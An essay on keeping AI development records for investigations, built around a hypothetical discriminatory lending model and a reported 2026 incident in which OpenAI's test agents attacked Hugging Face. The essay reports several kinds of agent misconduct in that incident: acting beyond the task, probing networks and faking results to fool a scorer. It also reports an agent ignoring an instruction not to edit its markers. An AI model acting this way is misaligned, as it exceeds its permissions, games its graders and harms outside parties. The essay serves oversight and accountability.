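Developers also need to set limits that the AI can't cross. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were only told to leave the markers alone, and agent 114 ignored that instruction. It would have been much safer to keep the code that writes the markers where the agents couldn't edit it.

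Strict limits can also block useful changes. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some weaker earlier versions of an agent were essential to later breakthroughs, so a rule that allowed only immediate improvements would have ended those lines of development. A developer can avoid much of this problem by letting agents try almost anything in an isolated test environment and applying the limits only to the changes it deploys.

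For the bank, a reasonable division might look like this:

| What the AI wants to change | Before the change goes into use | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's knowledge of mortgage products, by a fixed training method | Automatic, if it passes tests on old and new questions | The self-edit, adapter and test results |
| The assistant's tools and instructions | Another AI reviews it, and a person reads it if any test gets worse | The code before and after, the parent version and both reviews |
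| Rewards, choice of training data and tests | A person reads every change | The proposal, the reviewer and the reasons |
| Logs, monitors and these rules | The AI has no access | Every attempt to gain access |

This division suits a bank, which knows roughly what its assistant needs to learn. But a leading developer can't list in advance the ideas its research agents will have, so it would have to limit which files, data and computers those agents can reach, and record which of their changes nobody read.

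## Using the record in an investigation

An investigator usually starts from a harm and works backwards through the record to the decision that caused it. The Etzionis' lending case shows how this could work with a well-kept history. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, investigators tried it on a huge and incomplete record.

### The bank-loan case

In the lawsuit that Etzioni and Etzioni imagine, the plaintiffs have already shown a disparity between black and white applicants with similar credit scores. The court still has to decide whether somebody told the programmers to use race despite the bank's ban, whether the program found a stand-in for race by itself, or whether an update during its three years of use caused the disparity.

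Suppose the bank kept every version. The investigator takes 2,000 past applications, half from black applicants and half from white applicants with matching credit scores, and runs them all through each version. The results, invented for this example, look like this:

| Version | What changed | Black applicants rejected | White applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | First release | 21% | 20% |
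| September 2023 | New repayment data | 22% | 20% |
| May 2024 | Shopping data added | 31% | 21% |
| February 2025 | Faster software | 31% | 21% |

With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of 3 or 4 points, so the first two versions show no clear sign of discrimination. A gap of 10 points is too large to be due to chance alone.

The entry for May 2024 shows that the developers added data on applicants' shopping habits because it improved predictions of who would repay. To test whether this caused the gap, the investigator retrains the May version several times without the shopping data, and the gap falls to about 2 points. A simple program can also predict an applicant's race correctly from the shopping data alone 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The lending program therefore learned to use shopping habits as a stand-in for race after the May update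 added that data.

This could still have been deliberate. A manager may have chosen the shopping data because he knew it tracked race, and the weights would look the same either way. The investigator therefore checks whether the inputs include race or zip code, and whether a rule in the surrounding software overrides the model's decisions. Comparing the loan labels with the bank's own accounts would show whether someone had relabelled repaid loans from certain neighbourhoods as unpaid. If these checks find nothing, the best remaining evidence is the record of the approval for the shopping data, including the alternatives the manager rejected and the test results he had seen.

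| Finding | Entries that support it | Who is probably responsible | What a missing entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer's instruction | Race or zip code among the inputs, an added rule or altered data, and an order to do it | Whoever gave the order, and the bank if it approved or ignored it | Without the order, whether the programmer acted alone |
| A learned stand-in | No forbidden inputs, and a smaller gap after retraining without the suspect data | The bank, for the effect on applicants or for careless testing | Without the test results, whether anyone knew |
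| A later update | No gap before the update and a clear gap after it | Whoever approved the update, or a supplier that made it without telling the bank | Without the earlier version, whether the gap was already there |

If managers saw the 10-point gap in a June 2024 test and kept the program running, the bank also can't call the later rejections an accident.

If the bank had deleted the two middle versions, the investigator would find a 1-point gap in January 2023 and a 10-point gap in February 2025, but couldn't tell which of three updates, possibly approved by three different people, had widened it. American federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. A bank that routinely deletes old versions before anyone threatens to sue might therefore face no penalty.

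The same method works for other forbidden information. In the Etzionis' second example, a bank calls in a cancer patient's loan. Its program may have used illegally obtained hospital records, or it may have inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements, which the Etzionis describe as legal. The decision looks the same in both cases, but a record of where the data came from would show which source the program used.

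### What the Hugging Face investigators had to work with

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and outside researchers published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

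The outside report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had two main records. One was a copy of an improvised message board where agents had left one another about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

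Three researchers couldn't read all this, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol run twelve searches over the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of conduct, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. Sol explained what was happening in each passage it picked out and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then wrote up the most notable cases, and the researchers checked selected passages themselves. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

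The tools made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

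About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol itself. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them about the others, but they couldn't rule it out. Using a model from another company would have reduced this worry, though OpenAI would have had to let that model process its confidential transcripts.

The researchers' best check was to compare the two records. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. They looked for the agents that had written 15 random messages about the attack, but found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set.

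The wider set changed their account considerably. For example, they learned only then that agents had faked some of the results in the transcripts. The bank's investigator could run a similar check by picking loan decisions at random and seeing whether the history contains the version that made each one.

### What they established

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on Sol. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

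The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July, after Hugging Face published its own findings. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for roughly 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%.

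The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlap. But their explanation also seems more likely because agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes they were supposed to capture. They didn't submit the codes because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Learning how the scorer worked might have helped them with that problem, but stealing answers would not have.

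OpenAI also tried to trace the behaviour back to training, which is what a development history is for. It searched transcripts from earlier runs and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task during one run that contributed to the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI dates the first message on an improvised message board to 12 May, two months before the attack.

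Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged such behaviour. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues could not check OpenAI's findings about training because their agreement with the company excluded that subject.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain a result that an agent had faked. The known cases were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked results that Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts from OpenAI, unless the company means different logs.

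### How long it took and what remained unknown

OpenAI had some of the evidence well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using such a board and probing the network, but the staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the board's significance at the time.

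These dates, like the date of the bank's test in June 2024, help show what the company knew. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests about a week later, on 20 July, when it found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. The outside researchers arrived on 29 July and spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. An independent account of the agents' conduct took more than six weeks.

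Gaps in the record left some questions unanswered. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from the points where an agent happened to check the time. Resets of the agents' machines had erased some activity. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but can't rule it out. They also don't know why a large group of agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

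The researchers also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. They could read what the agents had written, but they could not repeat the situation with one fact changed to test whether, for example, the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been possible. A preserved checkpoint is much more useful if investigators have a secure place to run it.

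### Who can examine the record

Internal teams have the widest access and can start immediately. OpenAI's staff could examine training runs that the outside researchers never saw. But they were investigating their own employer, and their colleagues had made some of the decisions in question.

Outside auditors have less to lose from an embarrassing finding, but OpenAI controlled much of what these auditors could do. It set the dates, and the agreed questions left out its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The auditors could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from their report. It allowed them to publish 30 of the more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private version.

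The researchers took no payment apart from the free computing. They also state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, a simple safeguard that other auditors could copy. But they acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an auditor who needs the company's permission to come back can't be fully independent of it.

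A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has. The board investigates plane crashes in the United States and can compel companies to produce evidence.

METR wants broader investigations than this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether an agent might do something worse in other circumstances, which training runs strengthened the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner.

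Evaluators who are already inside the company could start earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator might have questioned the 27 June decision the same day, but only if they were allowed to open security records without asking first. Working in the same building for months could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise the people around them. It would help if someone other than the company chose and paid them, and if they could report a serious concern without its approval.

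Regulators can demand some documents under the laws described earlier, and courts can order parties to a lawsuit to hand over relevant evidence. A judge can also limit who sees that evidence, for example by letting the plaintiffs' experts study a lending program but forbidding them to share its details.

### Full copies or supervised access

An auditor with a full copy of the record can study it without hurrying, repeat tests and use any analysis tool. The company can't withdraw the copy when the findings become awkward. But the copy could be stolen, and some records are dangerous or private. The Hugging Face transcripts contain methods for breaking into computers, and a bank's records contain its customers' finances. If someone steals a copy of the model's weights, the company can't get them back.

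Supervised access reduces these risks but makes mistakes harder to correct. Wijk and colleagues lost track of which agent had written one passage they quote. They also added several episodes to their report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check the details against the transcripts.

American patent cases offer a compromise. The owner of secret software often puts its source code on a computer with no internet connection, where the other side's experts can read it and take away a limited number of printed pages. A development history could work similarly if an independent body held a sealed copy and auditors examined it in a secure room for as long as they needed. This would prevent the company from deleting the evidence and make it hard for the auditors to leak it. Someone would have to pay for the room and its security, which could be expensive if it held the weights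 of leading models.

### An incident exchange and a flight recorder for machines

Companies could also learn from each other's incidents. On 4 August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the draft as the start of an open discussion about how organisations can learn confidentially from AI security incidents. The alliance has more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, which names NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face in its account of the drafting.

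The exchange would collect reports, share them with affected organisations, look for common causes and publish recommendations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. These deadlines look feasible, since OpenAI made its first public statement the day after it connected its agents to the attack.

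Members would also have to preserve nine kinds of evidence after an incident. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* mentions prompts, tool calls, agents' identities and permissions, and human approvals, among others, and warns that such a list also determines which events institutions can recognise as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that a model can show unexpected abilities after release and cause new types of incident, so a fixed list will need revising.

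The evidence TinyFish names is about an agent at work, which would suit a case like Hugging Face, but the bank's investigator mostly needs training data and earlier versions of the program. The proposal is also mainly about security incidents, so it might not cover a discriminatory lending program.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the machine's sensors detect and the relevant parts of the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the machine caused an accident.

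Such a recorder is already running when something goes wrong, whereas a later order to preserve evidence can't recover what nobody logged. In the Etzionis' example of a speeding car, it would supply the log from the evening of the accident but not the development history.

### Whether liability discourages honest records

Companies' fear that their own records will be used against them also affects SAFE. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a company that preserves its logs to help others learn may also be preserving evidence for a lawsuit against it. Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that such legal and competitive pressures make voluntary disclosure inadequate, and proposes mandatory reporting.

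People usually reply that aviation solved this problem by protecting those who report their mistakes. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot describes using the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The report went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, rather than to the aviation regulator or an employer. NASA protected the pilot's identity, and filing promptly brought limited immunity for an unintended violation. According to TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports without a breach of a reporter's identity. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggests a similar confidential database where people who work on AI could raise ethical concerns.

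But this protection covers a person's report, not the aircraft's records. Airliners have to carry flight recorders, so an airline can't reduce its liability by leaving them out. The confidential system also doesn't protect anyone from the consequences of an accident or a crime. American law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but the people suing can still use the underlying facts. Published accident figures may even help the industry. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that customers trust aviation far more because the government collects such data.

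The bank could follow the same division. An engineer who promptly reports that shopping data predicts race would have some protection from punishment. The bank would still have to keep the old versions and test results, and rejected applicants could still use them in court. Fear of liability is therefore a strong objection to relying on voluntary records but a weaker one to requiring them. It still matters because staff can fill in a compulsory form without revealing much. Protected reports would help investigators find out what the forms left out.

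Aviation's system may not work as well for AI. Pilots have a personal reason to help prevent crashes because they could die in one, while a bank's engineer is unlikely to suffer from its lending decisions. Reports are also easier to keep anonymous in an industry with thousands of pilots and many similar flights. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a report that 700 agents had attacked another company would identify OpenAI even with every name removed.
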